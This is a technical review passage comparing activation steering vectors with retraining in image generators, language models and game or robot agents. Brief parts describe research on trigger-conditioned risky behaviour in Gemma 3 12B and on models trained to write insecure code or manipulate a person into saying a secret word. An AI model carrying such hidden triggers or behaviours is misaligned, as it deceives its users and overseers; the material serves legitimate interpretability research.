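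In some image generators, the tokens for parts of the image read from both the prompt's text and the rest of the image. Let m be the share of an image token's attention that goes to the text. Now shift every text key by the same vector δ_key and every text value by the same vector δ_val. The new share m′ satisfies

m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) × exp(q · δ_key/√d),

and the token's output changes by

(m′ − m) × (average text value − average image value) + m′δ_val.

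Suppose two image tokens each give 20 percent of their attention to the text. If the same shift δ_key makes q · δ_key/√d equal 1 for one token and −1 for the other, their shares become 40 percent and 8 percent. The information they receive from the text also differs between prompts, since the average text value depends on the words. A constant shift could therefore help a generator draw whatever lettering the prompt requests, without containing any of the letters.

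If a token attends only to text tokens, a shared key shift multiplies all of its attention weights by the same factor. This factor cancels when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, and a shared value shift adds δ_val to every output. The formulas are exact only when the shift is the same for every text token at the point where attention reads it. In real models, normalisation usually makes the shifts differ between tokens, which is another way the effect can vary with the input.

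Shifting a query also has input-specific effects, because the shift favours tokens whose keys point in a similar direction. Wang, Engels and colleagues seem to have found a case of this in the language model Gemma 3 12B (*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, 2025). They added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, which made the model choose risky options when a trigger appeared and safe options otherwise. This worked almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. When they restored the original queries at that token throughout the network, the trigger stopped working. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

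### Fine-tuning that amounts to one vector

Wang and colleagues studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model draws conclusions that are not stated in its training data. In one task, the model learns the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, then has to identify City 12345. In another, it is trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and has to describe the function in words or code.

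They fine-tuned one layer with a rank-64 LoRA weight change and recorded what it added to the activations at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The weight change could have used 64 directions, but almost every pair of recorded vectors lay nearly along the same line. This comparison ignores the vectors' lengths and signs, so it shows a fixed direction, as in a rank-one change, but the added vector may still vary in length and sign from token to token.

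To test whether a constant vector was enough, they extracted the common direction, scaled it to an average strength and added it as a fixed vector. On the function 3x + 2, the vectors matched fine-tuning in some early layers, but gave more variable results and generalised less well. This may be because a fixed vector can't vary in strength, or because the extraction was imprecise.

Vectors that the researchers trained directly matched or beat fine-tuning on every task except the one with the trigger, where neither the steered nor the fine-tuned model could reliably report that it had a trigger. For the cities and functions, the researchers used a fixed vector but added it only at the codename. Fine-tuning all layers almost never produced the right conclusions about cities and functions, so the meaningful comparison there is with fine-tuning one layer.

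In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended this to models that can describe behaviour they learned in training. They trained models to take financial risks, write insecure code, or play a game in which the model gets a person to say a secret word. The table gives the share of answers in which each model described its behaviour correctly.

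| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 LoRA, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 LoRA, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Bozoukov and colleagues' conclusion that both kinds of vector capture the full behaviour is too strong for the extracted vector, which lost 9 points on insecure code and 2 to 3 on the word game. The trained vector matched or beat the rank-1 LoRA everywhere, but on the word game it fell short of fine-tuning all layers. The scores cover only what the models said about themselves, and a steered model might describe insecure coding without writing the kind of code the fine-tuned model writes.

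### When to expect a match

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as riskiness or a particular city and can already use them, and that fine-tuning and steering both push the activations towards the concept. This fits the mathematics, since a fixed vector contains no information about the current input, so the layers after it must do all the input-specific computation.

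Edits should therefore match retraining best when the original network already has the skills that the new objective needs, as the Stockfish objection to Wentworth's proposal also implied. A maze agent that can find its way to cheese anywhere may need only a new destination. If the new objective involves opening doors and the agent has never encountered a door, there is no door-opening skill for a fixed vector to activate. The results for image generators are consistent with this. Fixed vectors recovered most of the gains from reinforcement learning, but less of what supervised training taught about unfamiliar subjects.

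An edit can fail to elicit a skill that the model has. Mistral can presumably write analogies, but the translated vectors almost never made it do so. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the skill is missing. It is better to check for the skill separately, for example by moving the cheese to the target square and seeing whether the original agent gets there. Researchers could then test the prediction by comparing edited and retrained agents on objectives that the original agent has the skills for and on objectives that it doesn't.

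## Comparisons in mazes, games and robot control

No study of game-playing agents or robots seems to have run that test, but several have compared an edited agent with some kind of reference. The oldest, on the maze agent, compares the action probabilities of the edited agent and its reference. The later ones mostly compare scores, such as returns or success rates, which can show that an edited agent performs about as well as a retrained one but not that it behaves the same way.

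### Moving the cheese

The maze agent's network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. To measure how well they could redirect it, Mini and colleagues took the cheese out of the maze, edited the activation for one target square, and computed the normalised path probability:

(π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n).

The score for each target square is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the shortest path from the start to that square. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one such path to each square. In 13-by-13 mazes, setting one activation to +5.5 gave an average score of 0.647 over all the squares. Editing all eleven cheese-tracking channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695.

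These are probabilities per step. An agent that made each correct move with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without deviating in 1.3 percent of runs, and at 0.695 it would do so in 2.6 percent. It would reach the target more often than that, because it can stand still for a step or turn back after a wrong move, but the measure does not count those runs. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, where the original agent tends to go.

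As a reference, the researchers put real cheese on the target square and left the network unedited. This produced higher path probabilities than either edit. The reference changes only the input and uses the same weights as the edited agent, so neither a difference in skill nor variation between training seeds can explain the gap.

The gap can reveal a mechanism that the researchers missed. Information about the cheese from the picture of the maze has to pass through the 128 channels at the edited depth. If only the eleven channels carried it, giving them the values they take when the cheese is on the target square would make the agent behave exactly as it does when the cheese is there. A gap means either that other channels carry some of the information or that the edit used the wrong values.

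Mini and colleagues favour the first explanation and conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms. The second explanation is hard to rule out, because they changed one number per channel and tuned its size by hand. Real cheese may change a channel in several places.

In another experiment, the researchers used natural values, replacing all the activations in the eleven channels with those from a different maze. They then looked at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. The agent's most probable move there changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. But the researchers didn't compare this with the effect of moving the cheese. A more precise test would start from a maze without cheese, copy in the eleven channels from the same maze with cheese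 on the target square, and compare the result with the agent's behavior when the cheese is really there. Any remaining difference would have to come from other channels.

In the same experiment, the measured effect depends heavily on which situations are included. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, replacing the eleven channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26 percent when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88 percent when it was in the same place. Most squares offer no choice between cheese and corner, so the average nearly hides an effect that is obvious at the decision square.

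A reference made by moving the cheese also has the original agent's faults. The original agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. If an edited agent matched this reference, that would show at most that the edit changed the agent's representation of the cheese's location, not that the agent has a new goal.

### Hiding the cheese

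Mini and colleagues came closer to the reference-policy test when they tried to make the agent ignore the cheese. They computed a "cheese vector" from the activations h at the agent's starting square:

v = h(maze with cheese) − h(same maze without cheese).

They subtracted v at every step and compared the agent's move probabilities in each square with those of the unedited agent in the maze without cheese. The edited agent behaved like this reference in two of the three mazes they show, but not in the third. They say such failures occurred in a few mazes but give no average distance.

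At the starting square, the match is guaranteed because subtracting v from the activations with cheese leaves exactly the activations without cheese, and the rest of the network depends only on those. The match is informative only at the other squares, where the agent's activations have changed but the vector hasn't. The vector also worked in other mazes, provided the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it didn't increase cheese-seeking, so the vector doesn't simply control how strongly the agent seeks cheese.

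### Copying weights in Craftax

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* studied an agent trained for a billion steps on a long list of achievements, such as making tools and fighting monsters. The researcher first looked for goals in the agent's activations with linear probes, which predict something from a weighted sum of activations. The probes accurately predicted the next achievement, the next item the agent would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with, but probes that used only the raw observation were also accurate. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors failed to make it pursue other goals.

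Editing the weights worked better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on twelve new rewards, including killing cows, making torches, mining coal and placing stone on lava. Each copy trained for 50 million steps with a heavy penalty on changing its weights. The researcher then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 percent of the total, was enough to match the fine-tuned agents' average returns over 1,000 episodes.

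This edit copies weights from the fine-tuned agent, which is also the reference. Copying all of them would reproduce that agent, so a match at 100 percent is automatic. The experiment therefore measures how few of the changes are needed. The penalty makes a low number more likely, because it discourages changes to weights that contribute little. The result shows that a small change is enough, but not that anyone could find it without retraining the agent first.

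A more independent comparison would copy weights from one fine-tuned agent and compare the result with other agents, trained from different seeds and without the penalty. The study did part of this by fine-tuning on each reward with five environment seeds. The most-changed weights overlapped far more between runs than expected by chance, which suggests that the method finds something stable about each reward. But the researcher did not compare how the resulting agents behaved.

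The researcher suspects that copying the weights strengthened existing reflexes and didn't redirect any planning. On this reading, training on coal may only have made the agent more inclined to mine coal whenever it sees some. Several findings fit:

- Each set of weights was tied to a particular reward, and there was no common set that could be pointed at any goal.
- When the researcher copied the weights for two rewards at once, the agent mostly pursued both.
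- Ten of the rewards were for things the original agent already earned something for doing, and the other two were for actions that helped it get around.

The probe results are weaker evidence for this reading. If the agent's surroundings make its next move obvious, a probe on the raw observation will do well whether or not the agent also represents a goal. Returns don't show whether the agent plans either, since a planner and an agent with only reflexes can kill equally many cows when the cows are in plain view. A more informative test would put the coal across water, so that the agent has to collect stone and build a crossing first. Even then, the edited and fine-tuned agents might match because both fail. Fine-tuning may also have strengthened the same reflexes, in which case matching the fine-tuned agent would not be evidence of planning.

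An edited agent can also do better than a retrained one. *Preference Goal Tuning* (2024) starts from Minecraft agents that take their goal as a list of numbers. It adjusts these numbers to make preferred runs more likely and leaves the agent's weights unchanged. In conditions unlike those used for tuning, this beat full fine-tuning by 13.4 percent. The paper attributes this to changing the goal without disturbing the agent's skills. If so, the fine-tuned agent shows less accurately what an agent with the target goal would do, and a comparison that requires the edited agent to match it would count the edited agent's better performance as an error.

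### Two routes to the same square

The study by Poupart and colleagues gives the clearest case of one kind of steering failing where another works. The agent starts in the middle of the left side of a small grid and has to reach the middle of the right side. A wall blocks the direct way, so it has to take an upper or a lower route, each four moves long. The original agent had learned only to reach the goal, and the researchers then tried to make it prefer one route. The table gives the probability that it took that route.

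| Agent | Upper route preferred | Lower route preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive steering | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Policy gradient steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Contrastive steering adds the difference between the agent's average activations in two sets of runs, here those along the preferred route and those along the other. This agent's network has no memory, so its activations h depend only on what it observes now. At the starting square, where it chooses a route, the observation is the same in both sets of runs. The contrast there is

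v = h_upper − h_lower = h − h = 0.

In practice the method averages over whole runs, so the vector isn't zero, but the difference comes entirely from squares the agent visits after choosing a route. The vector therefore represents being on the upper route, where the best move is usually to the right, whereas moving right from the starting square runs into the wall.

Policy gradient steering uses the gradient of the log-probability of each action, which differs between actions even when the activations are identical. To see why, suppose the network scores each move a by w_a · h and turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way. Ignore all moves except up and down, let p be the probability of going up, and let d = w_up − w_down. Then

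gradient of ln π(up) = (1 − p)d,

gradient of ln π(down) = −pd.

Give runs along the upper route a return of +1 and runs along the lower route a return of −1. The average gradient at the starting square, weighted by return, is

p × (+1) × (1 − p)d + (1 − p) × (−1) × (−pd) = 2p(1 − p)d.

This is zero only if the agent always makes the same choice. Adding a multiple of it to h raises the score for going up relative to the score for going down, as the researchers want.

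However, a fixed vector has side effects elsewhere in the grid. Poupart and colleagues give the original and steered agents' action probabilities at every square, for vectors fitted to one demonstration of each route. At the starting square, the probability of going up rose from 0.42 to 0.73. At the square directly above the goal, where the agent should go down, the probability of going down fell from 0.93 to 0.75, and the probability of going up into the edge of the grid rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

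The paper doesn't give the same map for the fine-tuned agent, so it is unclear whether that agent has this flaw. Its runs averaged 4.53 moves, compared with 4.51 for the steered agent and 4.36 for the original, so it also wastes some moves, though not necessarily in the same square as the steered agent.

The fine-tuned agent was also only lightly trained. It received three updates from a single batch of 20 runs, and the researchers then scaled the change in its weights to a suitable strength. Steering recovered 91 percent of this agent's gain for the upper route and 74 percent for the lower. If a more thoroughly retrained agent took the upper route 99 percent of the time, the 91 percent would fall to 70 percent. Further updates on the same batch didn't help, but ordinary retraining would collect new runs as the agent changed.

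### Chess puzzles

Poupart and colleagues used three versions of Maia, a chess network that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. They steered them towards three tactics: forks, which attack two pieces at once, and pins and skewers, which exploit two pieces in a line. They fitted each edit on 40 puzzles, with a reward of 1 for the correct move. The score is the average rise in the log-probability of the correct move on new puzzles. In the table below, the first two score columns are for one tactic's edit alone, and the last two are for all three edits together.

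| Player rating | Steered, one | Fine-tuned, one | Steered, three | Fine-tuned, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 0.425 | 0.444 | 0.897 | 0.931 |
| 1500 | 0.403 | 0.382 | 0.804 | 0.807 |
| 1900 | 0.418 | 0.412 | 0.928 | 0.911 |

A rise of 0.403 multiplies the typical probability of the correct move by 1.50, and a rise of 0.382 multiplies it by 1.47. Steering therefore achieved between 96 and 106 percent of the gain from fine-tuning, with 1,152 stored numbers instead of 663,552. The two methods' scores are about as close as any in these studies. The result also fits the idea that edits match retraining when the original agent already has the skills, since a network that predicts human moves has seen many forks.

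Combining the edits increased the gain for every tactic by at least half under both methods. Training on forks and pins apparently helps with skewers too, so the edits may strengthen something more general, such as looking for forcing moves. Both methods have this side effect, which is some evidence that they change the agent in similar ways, though the resulting agents may still prefer different moves.

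In chess, as in the grid, the study reports KL divergences only from the original policy. The researchers scaled every single-tactic edit to be about 0.1 nats from the original. By Pinsker's inequality, each resulting agent's average total variation from the original is at most 0.22, so a steered and a fine-tuned agent could be up to 0.45 apart. With all three edits, the distances from the original are about 0.69 nats for steering and 0.67 for fine-tuning. The same calculation then gives a limit above 1, which is uninformative because total variation cannot exceed 1.

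Poupart and colleagues already have both agents' move probabilities for the same puzzles, so measuring the distance between the two policies would take little extra work.

### Passing in football

In the football experiments, Poupart and colleagues took a simulated team's policy that often wins the ball back but rarely passes, and rewarded completed passes. They again scaled every change to about 0.1 nats from the original policy. The steered team completed 29.8 passes per match, up from 6.0 for the original team. The fully fine-tuned team failed as a reference because it completed only 4.8.

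The reference's gain is negative here, so the share of the gain recovered is meaningless. A researcher who had set a minimum return for the reference beforehand would have rejected this one. The steered team clearly passes more than the fine-tuned team, but that is because fine-tuning within this limit on policy change didn't produce the target behaviour.

Low-rank fine-tuning gives a better reference. The team trained this way completed 32.0 passes per match, so steering recovered 92 percent of its gain over the original team. But the steered team completed 29.8 of 64.0 attempted passes, or 47 percent, the same rate as the original team. The low-rank team completed 57 percent of its 56.4 attempts. Steering may have only made the players pass more often, while fine-tuning may also have taught them to choose better passes. The numbers vary so much between matches, though, that the difference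 in success rate could be due to chance.

Both teams also complete far fewer passes than a policy that specialises in passing, which completed 116 per match against itself in the same simulator. The limit on how far each agent could move from the original policy may have kept both teams from getting close to that number.

### Robot control

*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) edits models that control simulated robots from camera images and written instructions. These models start with random movements and refine them over a few steps. A small part of the network, called the Timestep Modules, adjusts the activations based on the current refinement step. In the model π0.5, it multiplies them by one vector and adds another, called the shift. Neither vector depends on the images, the instruction or the robot's progress.

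The original agents had learned by imitating demonstrations, and the retrained agents had further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded success at the task. The researchers subtracted the original shift vectors from the retrained ones and added the differences to the original agent's activations, multiplied by a strength α:

h ← h + α(retrained shift − original shift).

They tried four strengths from 0.5 to 2. The table gives success rates in percent. The first three rows are from LIBERO, a set of household-style tasks, and the rest are from two other benchmarks.

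| Tasks | Original | Retrained | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, best α | Share of gain at best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Goal | 82.8 | 93.6 | 84.4 | 88.2 | 50% |
| LIBERO Object | 95.4 | 99.2 | 97.6 | 98.8 | 89% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 85.0 | 96.6 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 60% |
| ManiSkill | 42.2 | 89.1 | 55.3 | 63.8 | 46% |
| MetaWorld | 42.8 | 69.2 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 63% |

The highest share, on LIBERO Object, is also the least certain. Retraining added only 3.8 points there, so an error of half a point in the steered agent's success rate would change the share by 13 percentage points. Picking the best strength from the reported results also overstates the share that steering recovers. At α = 1, where the original agent has exactly the retrained agent's shift vectors, the share ranges from 15 percent on LIBERO Goal to 63 percent on MetaWorld.

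As in Craftax, the edit comes from the reference. The results show that a handful of vectors, the same for every image and instruction, can reproduce at least half of the gain from retraining on most of these tasks. The original agent presumably had most of the necessary skills. Oh and colleagues found further evidence of this by measuring how far the original agent's activations lay along the shift directions. On four of the five sets of tasks, a probe using these measurements ranked successful runs above failed ones at least 98.6 percent of the time, even on tasks it hadn't been trained on.

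The researchers also combined weights from the two agents. π0.5 succeeded on 87.5 percent of ManiSkill tasks with retrained Timestep Modules and the original attention and feed-forward layers, recovering 97 percent of the gain from retraining. The shift vectors alone recovered 28 percent at α = 1, so the modules' other outputs must matter a good deal on these tasks. Keeping only the four strongest directions of change in each weight matrix still gave 88.4 percent.

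Another robot model, GR00T N1.5, behaved differently from π0.5. Retraining raised its success on LIBERO from 54.4 to 90.3 percent, but it reached only 61.3 percent with the retrained Timestep Modules alone and 57.9 percent with the other retrained layers alone. Most of the gain required both sets of changes, so the π0.5 result does not show that a small edit can stand in for reinforcement learning in robots generally.

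Steering could also improve the retrained π0.5 agents. When a probe detected that a run had drifted from the pattern of successful runs, the researchers pushed the activations back along a shift direction. This raised success rates on the held-out tasks by 2 to 4 percentage points, so retraining alone had not brought the agents to their best possible performance.

All these results are success rates, but comparing the policies directly would be fairly easy with these models. Researchers could give the steered and retrained agents the same images, instruction and initial random movements, then measure how much their final movements differ.

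## Comparisons in language and image models

Most comparisons in language and image models also rely on scores, but a few check whether the edited and retrained models succeed on the same inputs or share side effects. How much a match between the models proves depends on where the steering vectors came from.

Researchers can fit steering vectors to imitate a retrained model. As in the Craftax experiments, a match shows only that a small edit can capture most of what retraining changed. They can also train vectors on the same reward without using the retrained model. Because the edited and retrained models would come from separate training, close agreement would be stronger evidence that editing and retraining lead to the same behaviour. Finally, they can extract vectors from contrasting examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. This takes the least computation, but if it fails, the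 problem may be the extraction rather than steering itself.

### Vectors fitted to retrained image generators

The most detailed comparison is in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. The image generators in this study start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity, which says how to change the noisy image. The researchers took generators that others had retrained with reinforcement learning and fitted steering vectors to the original generators by minimising

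average of ‖ steered velocity − retrained velocity ‖².

The average runs over prompts, noise levels and noisy images. The images are the retrained generator's own outputs with noise added back, so they resemble the situations that generator visits. The reward doesn't appear in the formula, and the researchers used it only to choose when to stop fitting. The vectors differ between layers and between early and late steps, but are the same for every prompt. For the generator SD3.5-M, they contain 288,768 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the retrained model's LoRA weight change.

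The table gives the percentage of the reward gain recovered. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 predict which images or videos people will prefer. The lettering reward measures whether the requested words appear in the image, and GenEval checks whether the requested objects appear as described.

| Generator and reward | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 61.0 | 90.8 |
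| SD3.5-M, PickScore without KL penalty | 70.8 | 95.2 |
| SD3.5-M, lettering | 21.5 | 94.4 |
| SD3.5-M, GenEval | 12.2 | 95.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 64.7 | 90.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2.1 | 79.0 | 96.3 |
| Wan2.1 (video), HPSv3 | 59.3 | 111.9 |
| Wan2.2 (video), rule-based score | 60.8 | 89.8 |

The fitted vectors recovered 90.0 to 96.3 percent of the gain on the six image models. The video results are less certain. The 95 percent interval for Wan2.2 runs from 76.2 to 105.6 percent, and the steered Wan2.1 model overshot its reference. Of the six retrained video models evaluated, only these two had clearly improved on the measured reward, so the other four had no reliable gain to recover.

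The obvious alternative to fitting vectors is to add the average difference between the retrained and original activations at each layer. For PickScore, these averaged vectors were mainly too short. Scaling them up to the length of the fitted vectors raised their gain from 0.952 to 1.231 points, compared with 1.416 for the fitted vectors. For lettering, they pointed in the wrong direction. The part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the averaged ones produced 96 percent of the fitted vectors' gain on its own.

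Quite different vectors can also have nearly the same effect. The researchers fitted the lettering vectors twice, starting once from the averages and once from zero. The gains were 0.324 and 0.317, but the cosine similarity between the two sets was only 0.33, where 1 means the same direction. A set of vectors that reproduces the gain is therefore not the only possible description of what retraining changed.

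### How close the outputs came

The researchers also measured the velocities on new noisy images. This comes close to the reference-policy test because, if a generator adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size at each step, the KL divergence between two generators' next steps is proportional to the squared difference between their velocities. The fitted vectors closed 88.4 percent of the mean squared gap between the original and retrained generators' velocities for PickScore, and 68.9 percent for lettering.

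In unsquared distance, the steered PickScore generator was still 34 percent as far from its retrained counterpart as the original was, and the steered lettering generator was 56 percent as far from its own. The lettering edit recovered 94 percent of the reward but closed less than half of the distance between the original and retrained generators' outputs. Much of the remaining difference may lie in parts of the image that don't affect the lettering reward.

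A constant shift fits these changes better than random ones. As a control, the researchers replaced part of the LoRA weight change with random numbers, scaled to change the output by roughly as much, and fitted vectors to the result. The vectors reduced the fitting error by 44.0 and 32.6 percent for the two random changes, compared with 86.5 and 68.8 percent for the real ones.

### Agreement on individual prompts

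Two generators could earn equal rewards while succeeding on different prompts. To check this, the researchers looked at pairs of a prompt and a starting noise where the original generator failed and the retrained one succeeded. On GenEval, the steered generator succeeded on 91.4 percent of 641 such pairs. The retrained generator succeeded on 93.3 percent when it tried the same prompts with different noise. For lettering, the steered generator succeeded on 75.3 percent of 1,382 pairs, and the retrained one succeeded on 71.6 percent with different noise.

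This comparison favors the steered generator, because it had the same starting noise as the retrained one and the repeat attempt didn't. Given the same noise, a copy of the retrained generator would presumably have succeeded on all of these pairs. The steered generator also differed from the retrained one by succeeding on some pairs where both the original and retrained generators failed, 33.3 percent of them in GenEval and 27.3 percent in lettering.

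The study used one retrained model for each combination of generator, reward and training method, so its results don't show how this agreement compares with the variation between retrained models with different random seeds.

### Side effects and a shared route

Retraining on PickScore made images less colourful and less varied. In the table, a value of 1 is the original generator's level. Diversity measures how much the images for one prompt differ from each other, and the KL penalty reduces how far training moves the generator from the original.

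| Measure | Retrained | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, with KL penalty | 0.550 | 0.542 |
| Colour, without KL penalty | 0.379 | 0.377 |
| Diversity, with KL penalty | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Diversity, without KL penalty | 0.456 | 0.457 |

Each set of vectors reproduced the side effects of its own reference. Matching side effects is a stricter test than matching the reward, since an edit could raise PickScore without making the images duller. But some resemblance is expected, because the vectors were fitted to the retrained generator's whole output, including its side effects. Vectors trained only on the reward would better test whether the side effects come from the objective, but the study reports colour and diversity only for fitted vectors.

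Steering and retraining also seem to act through the same part of the network, the attention from image tokens to the text. When the image tokens used the original generator's text keys and values, with everything else left changed, the steered generators kept only 20.5 percent of their lettering gain and 10.5 percent of their PickScore gain. The retrained generators kept 26.4 and 24.5 percent.

The researchers then gave the retrained lettering generator the text keys and values from the steered lettering generator, and the retrained generator kept 95.2 percent of its gain. It kept only 44.0 percent when given the keys and values from the PickScore-steered generator. The steered and retrained lettering generators are nearly interchangeable at this point in the network, which is stronger evidence of similarity than equal rewards.

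### Subjects the generator had never seen

The match was weaker when retraining taught the generator to draw something new. DreamBooth is a supervised method that teaches a generator one subject from a few pictures. The researchers invented six people, used DreamBooth to teach FLUX.1-dev to draw each one, and fitted vectors to the results. The vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the gain in facial similarity, compared with 81 to 91 percent for a LoRA weight change with the same number of parameters.

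On four publicly available DreamBooth models, the vectors recovered 73 to 95 percent of the gain and the small LoRA recovered 94 to 100 percent. The vectors reproduced a subject's general appearance but missed details such as the painted face of a toy cat. On the generators retrained by reinforcement learning, a LoRA of the same size had no detectable advantage over the vectors. Evidently, reproducing the details of an unfamiliar face requires an edit that depends on the input, while improving lettering mostly does not require one.

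These image results all concern skill and style. Retraining made the generators better at rendering words, arranging objects, producing images that people like or drawing a particular face. None of the tests measured whether a generator pursues a goal as circumstances change.

### Reasoning with help from the retrained model

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) compared nine pairs of language models, each made up of an original model and a version retrained to reason at length before answering. Four of the retrained models were trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, and four by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained both ways.

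The researchers grouped the retrained model's sentences by their activations into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the original model towards the retrained model's next token. The steered system then writes its answer one token at a time.

1. The original and retrained models each choose a next token.
2. If they agree, the system writes that token.
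3. If they disagree, the retrained model's activations determine which kind of reasoning step to take.
4. The system adds the vector for that step to the original model's activations, at a strength chosen by a small extra network, and the original model writes the token.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the three retrained models that started from Qwen2.5-32B. GSM8K contains school-level word problems and MATH500 contains harder competition problems.

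| Retrained model | Test | Original | Steered | Retrained | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94 |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| Distilled | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32 |
| Distilled | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| Both (QwQ-32B) | GSM8K | 69.7 | 77.9 | 97.9 | 29 |
| Both (QwQ-32B) | MATH500 | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

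Steering closed about 76 percent of the gap to the models trained by reinforcement learning, averaged over all sizes and three tests. Venhoff and colleagues give 11 percent for distillation, although their results for the four distilled models average 8.5 percent. The higher figure seems to include QwQ-32B.

The comparison is fairest at 32 billion parameters, where the original model is the same and the retrained models are about equally accurate. Among the smaller pairs, steering often had a much larger accuracy gap to close when the retrained model was distilled. On MATH500, the distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 93.4 percent and the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 58.6 percent. But unequal gaps can't explain the whole result, because the difference is large at 32 billion parameters too.

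Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches new steps. They acknowledge that their method may simply be worse at finding vectors for distilled models.

The steered system needs the retrained model running beside it, so it isn't an edited agent in the usual sense. With the models trained by reinforcement learning, the system steered only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. The retrained model would have produced nearly all the other tokens too, and it determined when to steer and in which direction. The 76 percent therefore measures how well the original model carries out reasoning steps when the retrained model controls the steering. It doesn't show that the original model and a set of vectors could replace retraining.

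Control experiments partly show how much the retrained model contributes. For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full system recovered about 77 percent of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to between 20 and 28 percent, and steering at random positions reduced it to −8 percent for the smaller model and 28 percent for the larger. A more direct test would replace the retrained model with a classifier that uses only the original model's activations. If accuracy stayed about the same, that would be much stronger evidence that an edit can substitute for retraining.

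### Training the vectors on the reward

Vectors trained on the reward don't depend on the retrained model in this way. In the image study, the researchers froze SD3.5-M and trained only the steering vectors, starting from zero, with the same kind of reinforcement learning that produced the retrained generators. These vectors achieved 104.6 percent of the retrained generator's gain on lettering and 103.6 percent on PickScore. The fitted vectors had achieved less than the full gain on both, so the shortfall came from the fitting procedure, not from a limit on what constant vectors can do.

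Twenty-five people also compared images from the steered and retrained generators for 50 prompts. For each of the two rewards, they preferred the images steered with the reward-trained vectors 52 percent of the time. Each percentage is based on about 500 judgements, so its margin of error is at least 4 points. People apparently like the two sets of images about equally, but the images may differ in ways that don't affect preference.

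In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) did the same for mathematics. They added one trainable vector at the end of each layer of their language models and rewarded correct answers. For comparison, they trained all the weights of the same models on the same reward. The table gives accuracy in percent on the dataset used for training.

| Model | Dataset | Original | Fully trained | Steered | Share of gain |
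|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 116 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 92 |

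The steered models scored between 6.9 points below and 7.9 points above the fully trained ones, including in tests on the dataset not used for training. In most cases where steering scored clearly lower, rank-4 LoRA weight changes closed much of the gap, perhaps because their effect can depend on the input.

Some of the gain comes from the answer format. The reward requires a boxed answer, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 0.6 percent on GSM8K before training. Venhoff and colleagues measured 51.9 percent for the same original model, using different prompts and a language model as the grader. If that is closer to the model's real starting ability, steering recovered about 81 percent of the improvement on GSM8K instead of 94 percent.

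Sinii and colleagues compare only total scores. Given those scores, the two trained models in the first row of the table could both be right or both be wrong on anywhere from 53 to 95 percent of problems. The models had the same test questions, so it would be easy to compare their results question by question.

### What a single vector learned

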